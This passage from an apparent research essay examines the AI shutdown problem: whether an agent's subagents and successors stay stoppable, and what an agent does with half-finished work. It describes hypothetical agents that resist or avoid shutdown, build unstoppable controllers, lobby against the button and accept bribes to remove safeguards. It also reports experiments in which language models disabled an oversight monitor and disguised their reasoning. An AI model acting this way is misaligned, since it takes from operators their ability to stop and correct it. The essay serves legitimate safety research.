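The heavy-machinery result follows partly from Desideratum 5, which requires the agent to maximise the task utility until someone presses the button. A true maximiser takes the extra 0.1 of utility, regardless of the effect on its ability to shut down. An agent that gives up that 0.1 to have obedient controllers is therefore not exactly maximising the task utility, even before the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues acknowledge this tension with Desideratum 4 and leave open how much time and effort the agent should spend on preserving its shutdown behaviour.

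"At all costs" is the wrong answer too. As they note, an agent with that instruction might use valuable resources checking and rechecking that it could shut down if asked. On the building site, each test of the controllers might reduce the chance of a failed stop, say from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, but no number of tests would reduce it to zero, so the agent would never start building.

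The word "otherwise" in Desideratum 5 can be read as a constraint, so that the agent chooses the plan with the highest task utility among those that keep everything stoppable. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) propose an algorithm of this kind, which maximises an ordinary utility function subject to several conditions, including that a request to shut down leads to shutdown with probability 1. This removes the conflict in the example, because the agent is not allowed to choose the controllers worth 100. But if the agent takes the probability of 1 literally, no real crane meets the condition, and the problem of endless checking returns.

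In practice, somebody has to choose either an acceptable failure rate or how much task value the agent should give up for a proper shutdown. The weighted sum makes the second choice implicitly: if the shutdown button is as likely to be pressed as not, the agent will give up as much task value as it would otherwise lose in shutdown value. The designers' estimate of the harm from an unstoppable crane is therefore very important, and they have to make it before they know what the agent will build. They also have to define a proper shutdown, which is hard even for something as ordinary as a half-built building.

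### Agents that learn what people want

Instead of writing the agent's goals themselves, programmers can leave it uncertain about what people value and have it learn this from their behaviour, an approach called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The agent then treats an instruction to shut down as evidence that shutting down is the better option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2017 that such an agent can follow shutdown instructions without code written for that purpose. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked what happens when the agent's code contains a mistake.

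Carey describes a game in which the agent can take a safe action worth 1 to the human, or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the human's preferences. The agent's reward function is correct in 90% of cases, but in the other 10% a sign error makes the agent value the risky action at 2 or 54. Both values are higher than the 1 for the safe action, so the faulty agent takes the risky action regardless of what the human says or what it has learned. In 5% of all cases this causes a loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the game has a negative expected value for the human.

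Forcing the agent to obey helps, because the human can then order the safe action followed by a shutdown. The payoff is 1 with a sound agent and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. Giving the agent only the option to shut down does not help, because a faulty agent decides that the instruction is not worth following.

Then Carey gives the agent a way to avoid the state in which it can receive the shutdown instruction. The faulty agent avoids that state, and the loss is 50 again. A large reward for shutting down makes the faulty agent shut down, but it also makes every sound agent shut down, so the human gets nothing.

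Carey also tries a simple form of utility indifference, which gives the agent as much utility for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing from the button state. If the detour reduces the agent's utility by a trivial amount, the agent accepts shutdown and the human can again end up better off. But if the detour increases it by a trivial amount, the faulty agent takes the detour. Carey considers a gain just as realistic, since the agent might find another use for the parts of the shutdown mechanism.

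Carey restates the subagent requirement almost unchanged for this setting: the agent should have an incentive to create subagents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands. Carey counts the requirement as violated in two of the games, the one where a hard-coded agent can avoid the button state and the one where an indifferent agent can take a profitable detour. The detour game contains no separate subagent, but Carey argues that the detour can also represent an agent removing the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown, and so becoming a successor without a button. The game therefore supports the claim about self-modification, but is weaker evidence about delegation to other machines, which it doesn't represent. Its trivial gain plays much the same role as $\varepsilon$ in Theorem 6.

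The programmers could instead compute the reward so that the agent gets exactly as much by shutting down as by avoiding shutdown altogether. But the agent would then be indifferent, and its choice would often be undefined. They could tell it to defer to the human whenever options tie, but shutting down would always tie with the best alternative. The agent would therefore defer whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, which defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent.

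Carey recommends putting the stop in a small, simple module that engineers can verify rigorously and that can override everything else. The agent should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the agent's reward function is wrong. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such systems within the framework. With this module, fewer things would have to go right in a single agent. But each subagent would need its own copy, and verifying the module's code doesn't show that the agent has installed it.

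### What counts as something the agent built?

To apply a requirement about subagents, we need to know which systems it covers. Soares and colleagues don't define "subagent", but they mention new subsystems, new hardware, new processes and rewritten source code. This list clearly covers a copy of the agent on another server and an improved version that replaces it. The requirement doesn't cover the barrel of waste, because a barrel can't obey a command.

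The answer is less clear for existing systems that the agent modifies. In the heavy-machinery example, the agent writes new software for the machinery, and Soares and colleagues treat the result as the agent's responsibility. But suppose the agent changes one setting in an old backup program, and the operators' usual command no longer stops it. Calling the program a new agent seems strained, but the operators have still lost their usual way to stop it. It might be better to require that every system the agent modifies remain at least as easy to stop as before. The agent then wouldn't have to add a stop button to every old program it modifies, but it couldn't disable an existing one.

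An agent may also hire services it did not build. Suppose it places an order for a translation company's software to process a million documents. Stopping the agent should stop that order, but the company shouldn't have to shut down the software for its other customers. A sensible rule would let the agent place only orders that its operators can find and cancel.

Carey and Everitt come closest to covering this case. In their formal model, a system is shut down only when any subagents have shut down too. The model also separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, so it can represent an agent that obeys but can no longer shut down because of subagents it made earlier. They warn that switching off a system may be ineffective if it has outsourced its work to other agents. Ideally, they write, the agent should stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the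 user.

Under this standard, where a helper came from matters less than whether it is still doing the agent's work. But taken literally, the standard is impossible to meet, because a finished wall and an email that somebody has already read both continue to influence the world. It makes more sense if it covers only ongoing activity that somebody could call off.

People the agent has paid are the hardest case. A shutdown command can't stop a contractor the way it stops software, nor should it be able to. The operators can cancel the work and explain why, but only if they know the contractor exists. For people, then, the requirement is to keep records of these contractors and use contracts that the operators can end.

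Which controllers the designers penalize also affects what the agent does. Suppose they subtract points for every unstoppable controller that the agent builds, but not for those it hires. If the agent would lose 0.1 points by making its own controllers stoppable and 0.05 by hiring a firm with unstoppable ones, it hires the firm. Soares and colleagues object to penalties for much the same reason. One of the penalties they say designers might add is for constructing new agents without shutdown buttons. They argue that an agent whose goals conflict with its programmers' would look for exotic actions that the penalties don't cover.

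### Statements of the problem that leave subagents out

Several later authors define the shutdown problem more narrowly. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for agents that shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Thornley notes in a footnote that the 2015 notion of corrigibility also covers how an agent behaves when it creates subagents, but doesn't argue there for leaving that out.

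*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) again focuses on whether the agent itself can be shut down, and credits Hudson with the reasons for this focus. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, measured in steps before shutdown. An agent like this won't give anything up to make its own run longer. Thornley argues that such a simple condition is easier to train into an agent than one that depends on complex human preferences. A condition about subagents would be less simple, because people would first have to decide which copies, services and contractors it covers.

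The narrower condition permits some behaviour that operators would want to prevent. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent prefers whichever run of a given length results in more paperclips. Suppose it can choose between two runs of 100 steps, one of which leaves behind a factory that ignores stop commands. If its preferences count the paperclips made after its own shutdown, it will choose the run with the factory every time, without having resisted shutdown.

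In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) lists all four parts of corrigibility but leaves one of them, preserving shutdown as a system evolves, outside the paper's scope. Thorstad examines the premise, used in arguments for existential risk from AI, that people could not easily shut down malfunctioning agents. The paper therefore considers only requests to stop an agent whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Thorstad argues that the claim that it is difficult to build agents that comply with these requests needs much more support than it has received.

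The omission matters here because if an agent complies with the request but its subagents go on to cause the catastrophe, being able to shut down the agent has not protected anyone. Thorstad argues that an agent that cares about human preferences would take a request to stop as a sign that continuing is dangerous. This argument might extend to subagents, since such an agent might also want them to be stoppable. But the faulty agents in Carey's game disregard this kind of evidence because the values they use to interpret it are wrong.

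The narrower definitions still rule out some subagents. Thornley mentions agents that copy themselves to new servers as an example of resisting shutdown, so a copy made for that purpose would count as a failure. The definitions would allow the crane controller, which ignores the signal because a stop feature would have taken another hour to write. An episode-bounded agent is more likely to leave behind a subagent like the controller, for the same reason that it leaves a pump running.

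## What could make an agent build only subagents that can be stopped?

The agent in the heavy-machinery example builds controllers that ignore the stop signal because the correction term compensates the agent for whatever it loses through them after the button is pressed. A repair has to make such controllers a bad choice before anyone presses the button, without giving the agent a new reason to influence whether it is pressed.

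### A penalty for losing control

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) tested a repair in a simulated car factory. In each time step, the agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. A petrol car earns 2 points until people press a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 points after that. An electric car always earns 1 point. People press the button at the end of step 6 unless the agent influences them. The agent can also build nine cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. It plans with an exact copy of the simulated world, so its predictions are perfect.

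Without a correction term, the agent lobbies to postpone the press. Let $V_N(x)$ be the future score that an agent with the original goal could expect from state $x$ of the world, and $V_S(x)$ the future score of an agent with only the post-press goal. Holtman's version of the correction term, paid at the moment of the press, is

$$f(x) = V_N(x) - V_S(x)$$

With this correction, the lobbying stops.

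But this agent, like the one in the heavy-machinery example, plans roughly as though nobody will ever press the button. In one run, it gives up a step of production to improve its petrol line just before the press, and never uses the improvement. In another, something will disable electric-car production at step 10 unless the agent prevents it at step 3, which would mean building one car fewer. The agent doesn't prevent it, so after the press it builds electric cars for three steps and then builds nothing.

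Holtman therefore adds a penalty to the original goal:

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}-10{,}000 & \text{if } V_S(x)<5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The agent loses 10,000 points whenever an agent with only the post-press goal could not earn at least 5 points from then on. Because the penalty is part of the original goal, $V_N$ includes it, and the agent can't avoid it by getting the button pressed early. With the penalty, the agent gives up the one car and protects electric production. Holtman adds a sixth desideratum to the five from 2015, which is that the agent must have a reason to maintain the sensors and actuators (the devices through which it acts) it will need for minimally successful shutdown behaviour.

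The same penalty affects which subagents the agent builds. In a further simulation, the agent can interrupt production to build a second assembly line, which makes only petrol cars and has its own subagent in charge. One type of subagent stops when the main agent sends a signal, and the other never stops. Both cost the same. Holtman compared four designs for the main agent:

| Main agent | Second line it builds | Lobbying |
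|---|---|---|
| No correction, no penalty | Stoppable | For a later press |
| Correction only | Either, without preference | None |
| Correction and penalty | Stoppable | None |
| 90% of the correction, no penalty | Stoppable | A little, for a later press |

The penalty works here because an unstoppable line would bring the score after the press far below the threshold of 5. The unstoppable line loses 20 points per step, while the main line earns 10 by building electric cars. With Holtman's discount factor of 0.9, and assuming production continues indefinitely, the total is −100. A stoppable line loses 20 points only in the first step, because the signal takes one step to arrive. The total is then 80, so the penalty does not apply.

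The agent with only the correction has no preference between the two lines because they cost the same. If the unstoppable line cost one car less, the agent would presumably build it, as in Theorem 6. A penalty of 10,000 far outweighs that saving. The agent with 90% of the correction avoids the unstoppable line because a tenth of the post-press score still affects its choices, but that tenth also gives it a weak reason to lobby.

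### What the penalty leaves out

The penalty depends on the total score after a press, which can be acceptable even if one subagent is out of control. Suppose the unstoppable line makes four petrol cars per step instead of ten. It loses 8 points per step while the main line earns 10, for a discounted total of 20. This is above the threshold, so the agent can build the line without penalty. A threshold of 50 would rule it out, but a threshold of 90 would also rule out the stoppable line from the simulation.

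Holtman found a problem that no threshold can fix. Suppose a subagent runs a line that makes only petrol engines. The post-press goal subtracts points for finished petrol cars but ignores engines, so an unstoppable engine line doesn't lower $V_S$, and none of the four agents has a reason to give this subagent a stop function. After the press, the line would keep making engines that the factory had no use for.

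Another weakness is that the formula seems to favour lines that respond only to the main agent. In the simulation, the main agent sends the stop signal after the press. Suppose instead that the second line has its own receiver and halts as soon as people press the button. The correction gives the agent what the original goal would have earned from that moment on. With the line already halted, this is 20 points less per step, unless the agent could restart it. A line that responds only to the main agent avoids this penalty, since an agent with the post-press goal could still stop it. But if the main agent has crashed, or has itself stopped at the end of its episode, nothing can send the signal.

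Holtman makes four suggestions for the engine line:

- **Flexibility.** An agent that is unsure what it will need later has a reason to build subagents that it can stop and redirect, even if the control features cost extra.
- **Prices.** If agents usually buy their components, society could make sure that subagents with a stop function are always cheaper to build.
- **A better shutdown score.** Designers could add a penalty for any subagent that the agent originally created and that cannot be stopped. They would need to define "created by the agent" and "stopped" with as few loopholes as possible.
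- **Boundaries.** Some of what an agent starts may become entangled with other people's activities, such as a hobby club that it pays for. Rules modelled on property rights could mark out what the agent is responsible for stopping.

The suggestion about prices directly addresses Theorem 6. If the stoppable version of a subagent is cheaper, the agent has a reason to build it even if its goal stays the same. But this doesn't help with software that the agent writes itself.

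Holtman relies on the first suggestion and assumes that the need for flexibility will be enough to satisfy Desideratum 4. The paper's claim to meet all the desiderata therefore depends partly on an expectation about how advanced agents will behave, which the proofs do not establish. For an episode-bounded agent, this expectation looks doubtful towards the end of the episode. Suppose adding a stop function loses the agent 0.2 points, and in each remaining step there is a 1% chance that redirecting the subagent would gain 5. The function then gains an average of 0.05 points per step, so adding it is worthwhile only if more than four steps remain. A subagent started just before $T$ is the most likely to keep running after the episode ends, and the agent has almost no reason to keep that subagent flexible.

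People might still be able to deal with the engine line after noticing it. Holtman suggests using the button to make the agent accept a new goal, instead of trying to define a perfect shutdown in advance. The new goal could refer directly to the harmful subagent. This sensibly avoids having to predict every problem, but it works only if the subagent still takes orders.

### Successors and bribes

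Desideratum 4 also covers successor agents, and Holtman has a stronger result for them. An agent that judges the future by its present goal normally avoids replacing itself with an agent that would act on a different goal. Holtman proves that this tendency also protects the part of the goal that applies after the stop button is pressed, as long as there is some chance of a press.

The agent can still be bribed to give up this protection. In one simulation, a creature called the Bribal Cat offers it new petrol cars if it removes its correction term. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and its successor then lobbies against the button press. Adding a penalty of 10,000 points for any change of goal raises the necessary bribe to more than 5,000 cars. Holtman warns that too high a penalty could lead an agent to devote many resources to protecting its goal from remote dangers such as giant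 meteorites. The penalty for losing control is just as large, so it could plausibly cause a similar problem.

The correction can also give the agent a reason to build a sabotage device. Because $f$ subtracts $V_S$, anything that lowers $V_S$ increases the correction at the press. The agent can therefore benefit from building a device that would disrupt electric-car production if it detected an agent with only the post-press goal. The real agent keeps its combined goal, so the device never goes off, but the device's existence lowers $V_S$. Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage and gives a revised correction term to prevent it. The first proof had ruled out the device by assuming that nothing in the world reacts to the agent's goal.

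### Making refusal free

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes a way to turn almost any goal into one that accepts shutdown and other changes. The agent gets a free way to refuse such changes, together with a reward for not using it. The transformation has four steps:

1. Every action comes in two versions. One refuses any update that arrives through the official channel while the action is under way, and the other accepts it. Refusing costs nothing, so the agent has no reason to spend effort on blocking the channel.
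2. The agent predicts how well each action would serve its original goal if it refused updates.
3. The predicted value becomes the reward for both versions of the action, and the accepting version earns a small bonus as well.
4. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses, before the action has any effect, and gives no weight to later rewards.

Write $a_0$ for the refusing version of action $a$ and $a_1$ for the accepting one. If $Q_G(s,a_0)$ is the expected total under the original goal $G$ when the agent takes $a_0$ in state $s$, the new reward is

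$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q_G(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot\mathbb{1}[i=1]$$

where the last term adds the bonus $\delta$ only if the agent accepts updates.

In Hudson's example, an agent on a grid has to reach a target. The direct route crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button off the route disables such requests. The values below are made up for illustration and use a bonus of 1.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
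|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 4 | 11 |
| Disable requests first, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Disable requests first, accept | 9 | 10 |

Under the original goal, the agent goes directly and refuses. If the designers only forbid refusal, it takes the detour, because 9 is better than 4. Under the transformed goal, it goes directly and accepts.

The method resembles MONA, except that the AI system itself, instead of an overseer, estimates later value. Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and that the agent performs just as well as before until an update arrives. The proof applies to goals that place no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. It also requires that blocking the channel leave the agent at least slightly worse off, since otherwise the agent might block it.

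### Extending the transformation to subagents

A subagent that ignores shutdown requests may get more work done than one that obeys them. The predictor in step 2 would count this in favour of building it, so the basic transformation doesn't satisfy Desideratum 4.

Hudson's recursive version makes two changes. The agent can also refuse updates on behalf of every agent that descends from it. In the calculation, a stoppable subagent then loses nothing by being stoppable, because the agent could always refuse the request for it. The other change is a penalty on a set of actions, $A_{NRC}$, that create agents which aren't *recursively corrigible*. A recursively corrigible agent accepts updates and has no reason to create agents that lack the same property. The penalised reward is

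$$R_P(s,a)=Q_G(s,a)-\delta_P\cdot\mathbb{1}[a\in A_{NRC}]$$

The penalty $\delta_P$ must exceed the difference between the highest and lowest possible values of $Q_G$, so that no gain in $Q_G$ can outweigh it. Applying the basic transformation to this reward gives the final goal.

If values in the heavy-machinery example run from 0 to 100 and the penalty is 101, controllers that ignore the stop signal now score 100 − 101 = −1. Controllers that obey it score 99.9, so the agent builds the ones that obey. The bonus for accepting updates doesn't change this, because it is the same for both.

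Theorem 3.6 of the paper states that the resulting goal is recursively corrigible, with no loss of performance until someone requests an update. However, the theorem measures performance by the penalised goal. By the original goal, the agent in the example has given up 0.1 to include the stop function, though most operators would gladly accept that loss.

The larger difficulty is that Hudson assumes the set $A_{NRC}$ is known. A full definition of the actions that create new agents is outside the paper's scope. As a short-term approximation, Hudson suggests using the actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. This would leave out a scheduled job, an existing language model that the agent starts with new instructions, and the crane controller if the agent wrote it as ordinary code.

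The method handles Holtman's engine line only if somebody recognises that setting it up belongs on the list. The agent then loses $\delta_P$ for creating an unstoppable subagent, whether or not engines lower anybody's score.

### What the experiments tested

In Hudson's first experiment, small neural networks learned the grid task with two shutdown tiles, only one of which belonged to the official channel. Each tile triggered a shutdown 90% of the time unless the agent had pressed a button to disable it. The networks were meant to disable only the unofficial tile and accept an official request. Across 64 training runs, networks with the transformed goal accepted official shutdown 89% of the time when both tiles were active and 92% of the time when only the official one was, which is about as high as possible given that a request didn't always come. No other configuration reached 10%. Networks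 that had no option to refuse often disabled the official channel instead, in 62.5% and 79.7% of runs respectively.

In the second experiment, agents earned points for picking ripe and unripe fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that would make them pick only ripe fruit. Ordinary agents refused about 95% of the updates. Agents with the transformed goal accepted between 95% and 98%, depending on how much fruit there was. A large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well when fruit was plentiful, with 96% accepted, but acceptance fell to 74% when fruit was scarce.

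Hudson also gave three language models 64 programming problems whose tests they could pass only by cheating. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and block the code if it detected an intention to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did 73% of the time on average. With a prompt describing the transformed goal, this fell to 1%. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%, though nearly all the original attempts came from one model. The models still cheated on about 92% of the problems, as the prompt instructed.

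This last result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor". Following this instruction would by itself produce most of the improvement. The grid experiments are better evidence, because the networks learned from rewards.

None of the three experiments has an agent create another agent, so they don't test the recursive version. The claim about subagents depends on Theorem 3.6 and on the assumption that the list is complete.

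### Objectives that subagents inherit

Instead of penalising a list of bad creations, designers could make every new agent inherit the objectives of its creator. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes this approach and claims a guarantee for agents that start others. In each round, the agent can act at once, wait for a person to approve an action, or switch itself off. Its reward is a weighted sum of five objectives:

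- $U_1$ rewards waiting for approval, and penalises acting without it or switching off.
- $U_2$ penalises changes in how likely the off switch is to work.
- $U_3$ rewards true statements and penalises false ones.
- $U_4$ is an impact penalty. It compares the agent's effect on a range of other goals with what would have happened had it done nothing in that step.
- $U_5$ rewards the task itself.

The weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ decrease down the list. Nayebi makes the gaps between them large enough that no gain on the task can compensate for, say, acting without approval or lying.

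In the many-round version, an agent can start a new agent. Nayebi's definition of corrigibility requires every such agent to meet the same safety conditions in all later rounds. The main theorem defines the action of starting an agent so that the new agent automatically receives the five objectives. The theorem therefore assumes that subagents are corrigible rather than proving it. This rule could be reasonable for copies of the same system, but a simple pump controller has no set of objectives to which the five could be added.

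The theorem limits the probability that, at some point in $T$ rounds, the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or takes an irreversible step:

$$\Pr(\text{failure})\le\left(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+\frac{4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}}{1-\gamma}\right)\left(\sum_{j=1}^{3}\frac{1}{\Delta_j-\varepsilon_0}\right)\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{-t}\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ is how far the agent's planning falls short of the best possible, $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in its learned reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The three margins $\Delta_j$ measure how strongly the safety objectives outweigh whatever competes with them. The list of failures leaves out disobedience by a subagent because the theorem assumes that subagents inherit the right objectives.

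The bound applies only if every margin exceeds

$$\varepsilon_0=\frac{2B_{\max}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the four safety weights plus the largest possible weighted task reward. This condition is very restrictive. The margin $\Delta_3$ is always smaller than $\alpha_4$, while $B_{\max}$ is more than $4\alpha_4$, because $\alpha_4$ is the smallest of the safety weights. The condition therefore requires

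$$\alpha_4>\frac{8\alpha_4\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which holds only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9. A reward two rounds away would then count for less than 1/81 of its value, or about 1.2%. The theorem covers only agents that almost ignore the future.

The last factor in the bound is also a problem. With $\gamma$ below 1/9, each term in the sum is more than nine times the one before, so over ten rounds the sum exceeds 435 million. A probability bound is uninformative unless it is below 1, and the agent's errors would have to be tiny for this one to be. The theorem as stated therefore gives little practical assurance about an agent that works for many rounds.

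The approval requirement may be more useful than the bound. If the agent waits for approval before every action, a person sees each request to start a subagent and can reject it. The subagents must then wait for approval too, so a factory with twelve of them would send requests steadily. Nayebi's separate result that people benefit from the agent assumes that the overseer switches it off whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, given the available information. A person who approves hundreds of requests a day might not manage this.

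### Two designs that say little about new agents

Another design divides the agent into two parts that must agree on every action. One part pursues the task utility and plans as though nobody will press the shutdown button, while the other pursues the shutdown utility and plans as though somebody will. If either part rejects an action, the agent takes a default action, such as doing nothing. Because both parts treat the state of the button as fixed, neither has an obvious reason to try to change it.

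In the heavy-machinery example, the shutdown part rejects controllers that ignore the signal, because they would give it a utility of −1,000, while doing nothing would give it 0. Obedient controllers also give it 0, so it doesn't reject them, and the task part gets 99.9. The argument for stoppable subagents goes little further than this and isn't a proof. If the shutdown part's utility ignored engines, it would accept an unstoppable engine line. It might also accept a successor that checks the button only once, when the shutdown part expects the press. Designers could add a separate part for each time the button could be pressed, but all the parts would then have to agree on each action. The default action is also hard to choose, because if doing nothing is the best possible result for the shutdown part, that part can block all useful work.

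Thornley's agents, which have preferences only between runs of the same length, would not accept even a small loss to block their stop button. Blocking it would make a long run more likely, but the loss would leave the agent slightly worse off in a run of any given length. By the same comparison, if building controllers without a stop function saves some work, the agent is slightly better off with them in a run of any length, so it builds them unless its goals also count the later damage.

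Hudson also objects that an agent of this kind treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as though survival were certain. It might then keep machinery running after the command to prepare for a continuation that will almost never happen.

### Recognising and predicting

The engine line is a useful test of all five designs because it does harm that an ordinary shutdown score may not include.

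| Design | What it must recognise or predict | Does it prevent an unstoppable engine line? |
|---|---|---|
| Holtman's penalty | The score that an agent with the post-press goal could still reach | Only if the score counts engines |
| Hudson's recursive version | Every action that creates an incorrigible agent, and the value of each action with updates refused | Yes, if setting up the line is on the list |
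| Nayebi's inherited objectives | Every action that starts an agent, and its effects on the off switch and other goals | Only if the line counts as an agent and can hold the objectives, or a person refuses approval |
| Two parts with a veto | The shutdown utility that would follow if somebody pressed the button | Only if the utility counts engines |
| Thornley's preferences | The results of each option for every possible length of run | No, unless the agent's own goals count the harm |

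For an episode-bounded agent, it matters whether a design relies on predicting harm or on recognising the creation of a subagent. Holtman's penalty and the shutdown part's veto both depend on forecasting a future score. If that score stops at $T$, an unstoppable line that begins work at $T+1$ doesn't lower it. A penalty for creating the line applies when the agent creates it, within the episode, so the agent has a reason to avoid the penalty even though it gives no weight to what the line does later.

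Recognition also has limits. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof relies on the halting problem, which no general method can solve: determining whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop. Nayebi also argues that checking a fixed number of steps is feasible. Such a check would suit subagents that switch themselves off before the checked period ends, but a process left running could pass it and cause harm afterwards.

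Operators don't have to judge every possible agent, though. They could approve a few designs they have examined and put every other launch on Hudson's list. The agent would lose some useful work because it couldn't launch harmless programs that nobody has examined, but this is usually a better mistake than leaving an unknown program running. The operators would still have to notice each launch. This is fairly easy on a single computer, where the operating system starts every program, and much harder when the agent can order its engines from another company.

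## What should happen to half-finished work when an agent stops?

An agent that obeys every stop command, and has built only subagents that obey too, still needs to know what to do when the command arrives. If it runs on one computer and has barely affected the outside world, Soares and colleagues suggest that it could save its state to disk and turn off the power. They end their 2015 paper with a harder case, in which the agent has started to construct a building. If it immediately gives up control of its heavy machinery, it may endanger people nearby. But if it has to take down everything it has started, parts of the agent must stay active for hours or days after the stop command.

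Half-finished work is a harder problem when it involves dangerous materials. Soares and colleagues suspect that any shutdown policy that requires the agent to dispose of them would be open to *perverse instantiation*, in which an agent meets the wording of a goal in a way its designers never intended. For example, an agent told to leave no hazardous waste on the site could dump the waste in a river, or keep running for years to guard it. The paper's proofs avoid this problem by assuming that the programmers already have a suitable shutdown utility, an assumption Soares and colleagues admit is unrealistic.

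### Freeze, finish or undo

An agent can respond to a stop signal in three basic ways. It can *freeze*, which means taking no further action and leaving everything as it stands. It can *finish* the task and then stop. Or it can *undo* the work done so far and then stop. Each of these is sometimes wrong:

- **Freeze.** A crane is holding a steel beam over a street. Someone has to lower the beam.
- **Finish.** The operators press the button because the agent is demolishing the wrong house.
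- **Undo.** The agent has replaced a leaking gas pipe but has not yet refilled the trench. Undoing the work would put the leaking pipe back.

An agent that finishes or undoes its work keeps acting after people have told it to stop. If people stopped it because they no longer trust its judgement, they have little reason to trust it to clean up. An agent that freezes immediately avoids this problem, but freezing doesn't stop processes already under way, such as concrete setting or a standing order paying out every month.

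For machinery, engineers can often combine the responses by writing a short routine in advance that lowers the load and locks the crane, after which the agent freezes. This works because the engineers know what a safe crane looks like and can test the routine before anyone needs it. Promises to other people are harder because there may be no safe state to return to.

### The house move

Suppose a tenant asks an agent to arrange a move. The agent gives notice on the old flat, and the lease will end in four weeks. The tenant then stops the agent before it signs the lease on a new flat.

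If the agent freezes, nothing bad happens that day, but four weeks later the tenant has nowhere to live. The tenant may not have expected this, because they left the paperwork to the agent. If the agent finishes, it signs a contract for perhaps a year's rent after the tenant has told it to stop. The tenant may have stopped it because the new flat was a mistake. If the agent tries to undo its work, it has to withdraw the notice, which needs the old landlord's consent, and the landlord may already have promised the flat to someone else.

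The best remaining response is probably for the agent to do nothing more except send the tenant a list of what it has promised, to whom, and by when somebody has to act. The tenant can then decide what to do, though they may not still have a good option.

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes a very similar scenario. An assistant pays a holding deposit to take a flat off the market, then asks the letting agency's AI agent to collect the application documents. The agency's agent demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor detects the overreach and halts the whole process. The user's data stays private, but the user loses the deposit and gets a generic error message.

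Bhatia and Neuman accept that the monitor was right to withhold the data, but they object that engineers would record the halt as a success even though it left the user worse off. A person faced with the same demand could have negotiated, complained to somebody senior or decided to hand over the documents to save the deposit, but the monitor never offered the user that choice.

### Plans that can be called off

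The tenant's options were poor because of what the agent did before it stopped. It could have signed the new lease first, or asked the old landlord to agree in writing that the tenant could withdraw the notice within two weeks. Either step would have brought its plan closer to an *abortable plan*, one that people can call off at any point with little net effect on the world.

The standard illustration is an AI system that is told to paint a car pink and does so by building tiny self-copying machines. A shutdown button switches off the AI system, but the machines it has already built may keep copying themselves and painting. With an abort button, the system has designed the machines from the start so that a single instruction makes them and all their copies quietly destroy themselves.

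A shutdown button controls what the agent does next, whereas an abort button concerns the combined effect of the unfinished plan and the abort. Machines that merely obey stop commands, as Desideratum 4 requires, could halt and leave a layer of inert machinery over the car and the garage. An abortable plan has to deal with that layer too. The abort itself should need very little further action from the agent, so most of the effort comes before anyone gives the order.

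An agent with the 2015 correction term has no reason to make this effort, because it plans as though nobody will ever press the button. It would give notice on the flat first if that saved a single day's rent. Carey and Everitt discuss an alternative called causal indifference, in which the agent plans both for being told to stop and for not being told, and ignores its own influence over which happens. This agent has a reason to prepare for a stop, but how well it prepares depends on what its shutdown score counts. If the score measured only whether the agent had switched off, it would not count what happened to the tenant's lease.

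### Compensating steps

Database engineers faced a version of this problem decades ago. A bank transfer should change both accounts or neither, so the database usually locks the records until the transaction finishes. This works for a transfer that takes a fraction of a second, but a job that runs for hours would delay other transactions that need the same records. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed breaking such a job into a series of short transactions, which they called a *saga*.

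Each step $T_i$ takes effect as soon as it is done, and has a compensating step $C_i$ that makes up for it. If the job fails after step $j$, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order:

$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_j, C_j, \dots, C_2, C_1$$

The database guarantees that either every step of a saga completes or compensating steps amend the part that ran. Other users can see and use the results of a step before the saga ends, so compensation doesn't restore the earlier state as cancelling a locked transaction does. For example, a cancelled hotel booking may still incur a fee.

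Undoing a step also may not be enough. Korth and colleagues, in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, explain that if a second transaction has used data written by the first, restoring the old data leaves the second one's results in place. Cancelling the second transaction may force the system to cancel a third, and so on uncontrollably. In the same way, withdrawing the notice would require the old landlord to break a promise to a new tenant, who may have given notice somewhere else.

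For the house move, the steps and their compensations might look like this:

| Step | Compensating step | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a holding deposit | Ask for a refund | The terms of the deposit |
| Sign the new lease | End it early | A break clause, or the new landlord's consent |
| Give notice on the old flat | Withdraw the notice | The old landlord's consent |
| Book a removal van | Cancel it | The firm's cancellation fee |
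| Send bank statements to the agency | None | The agency has already read them |

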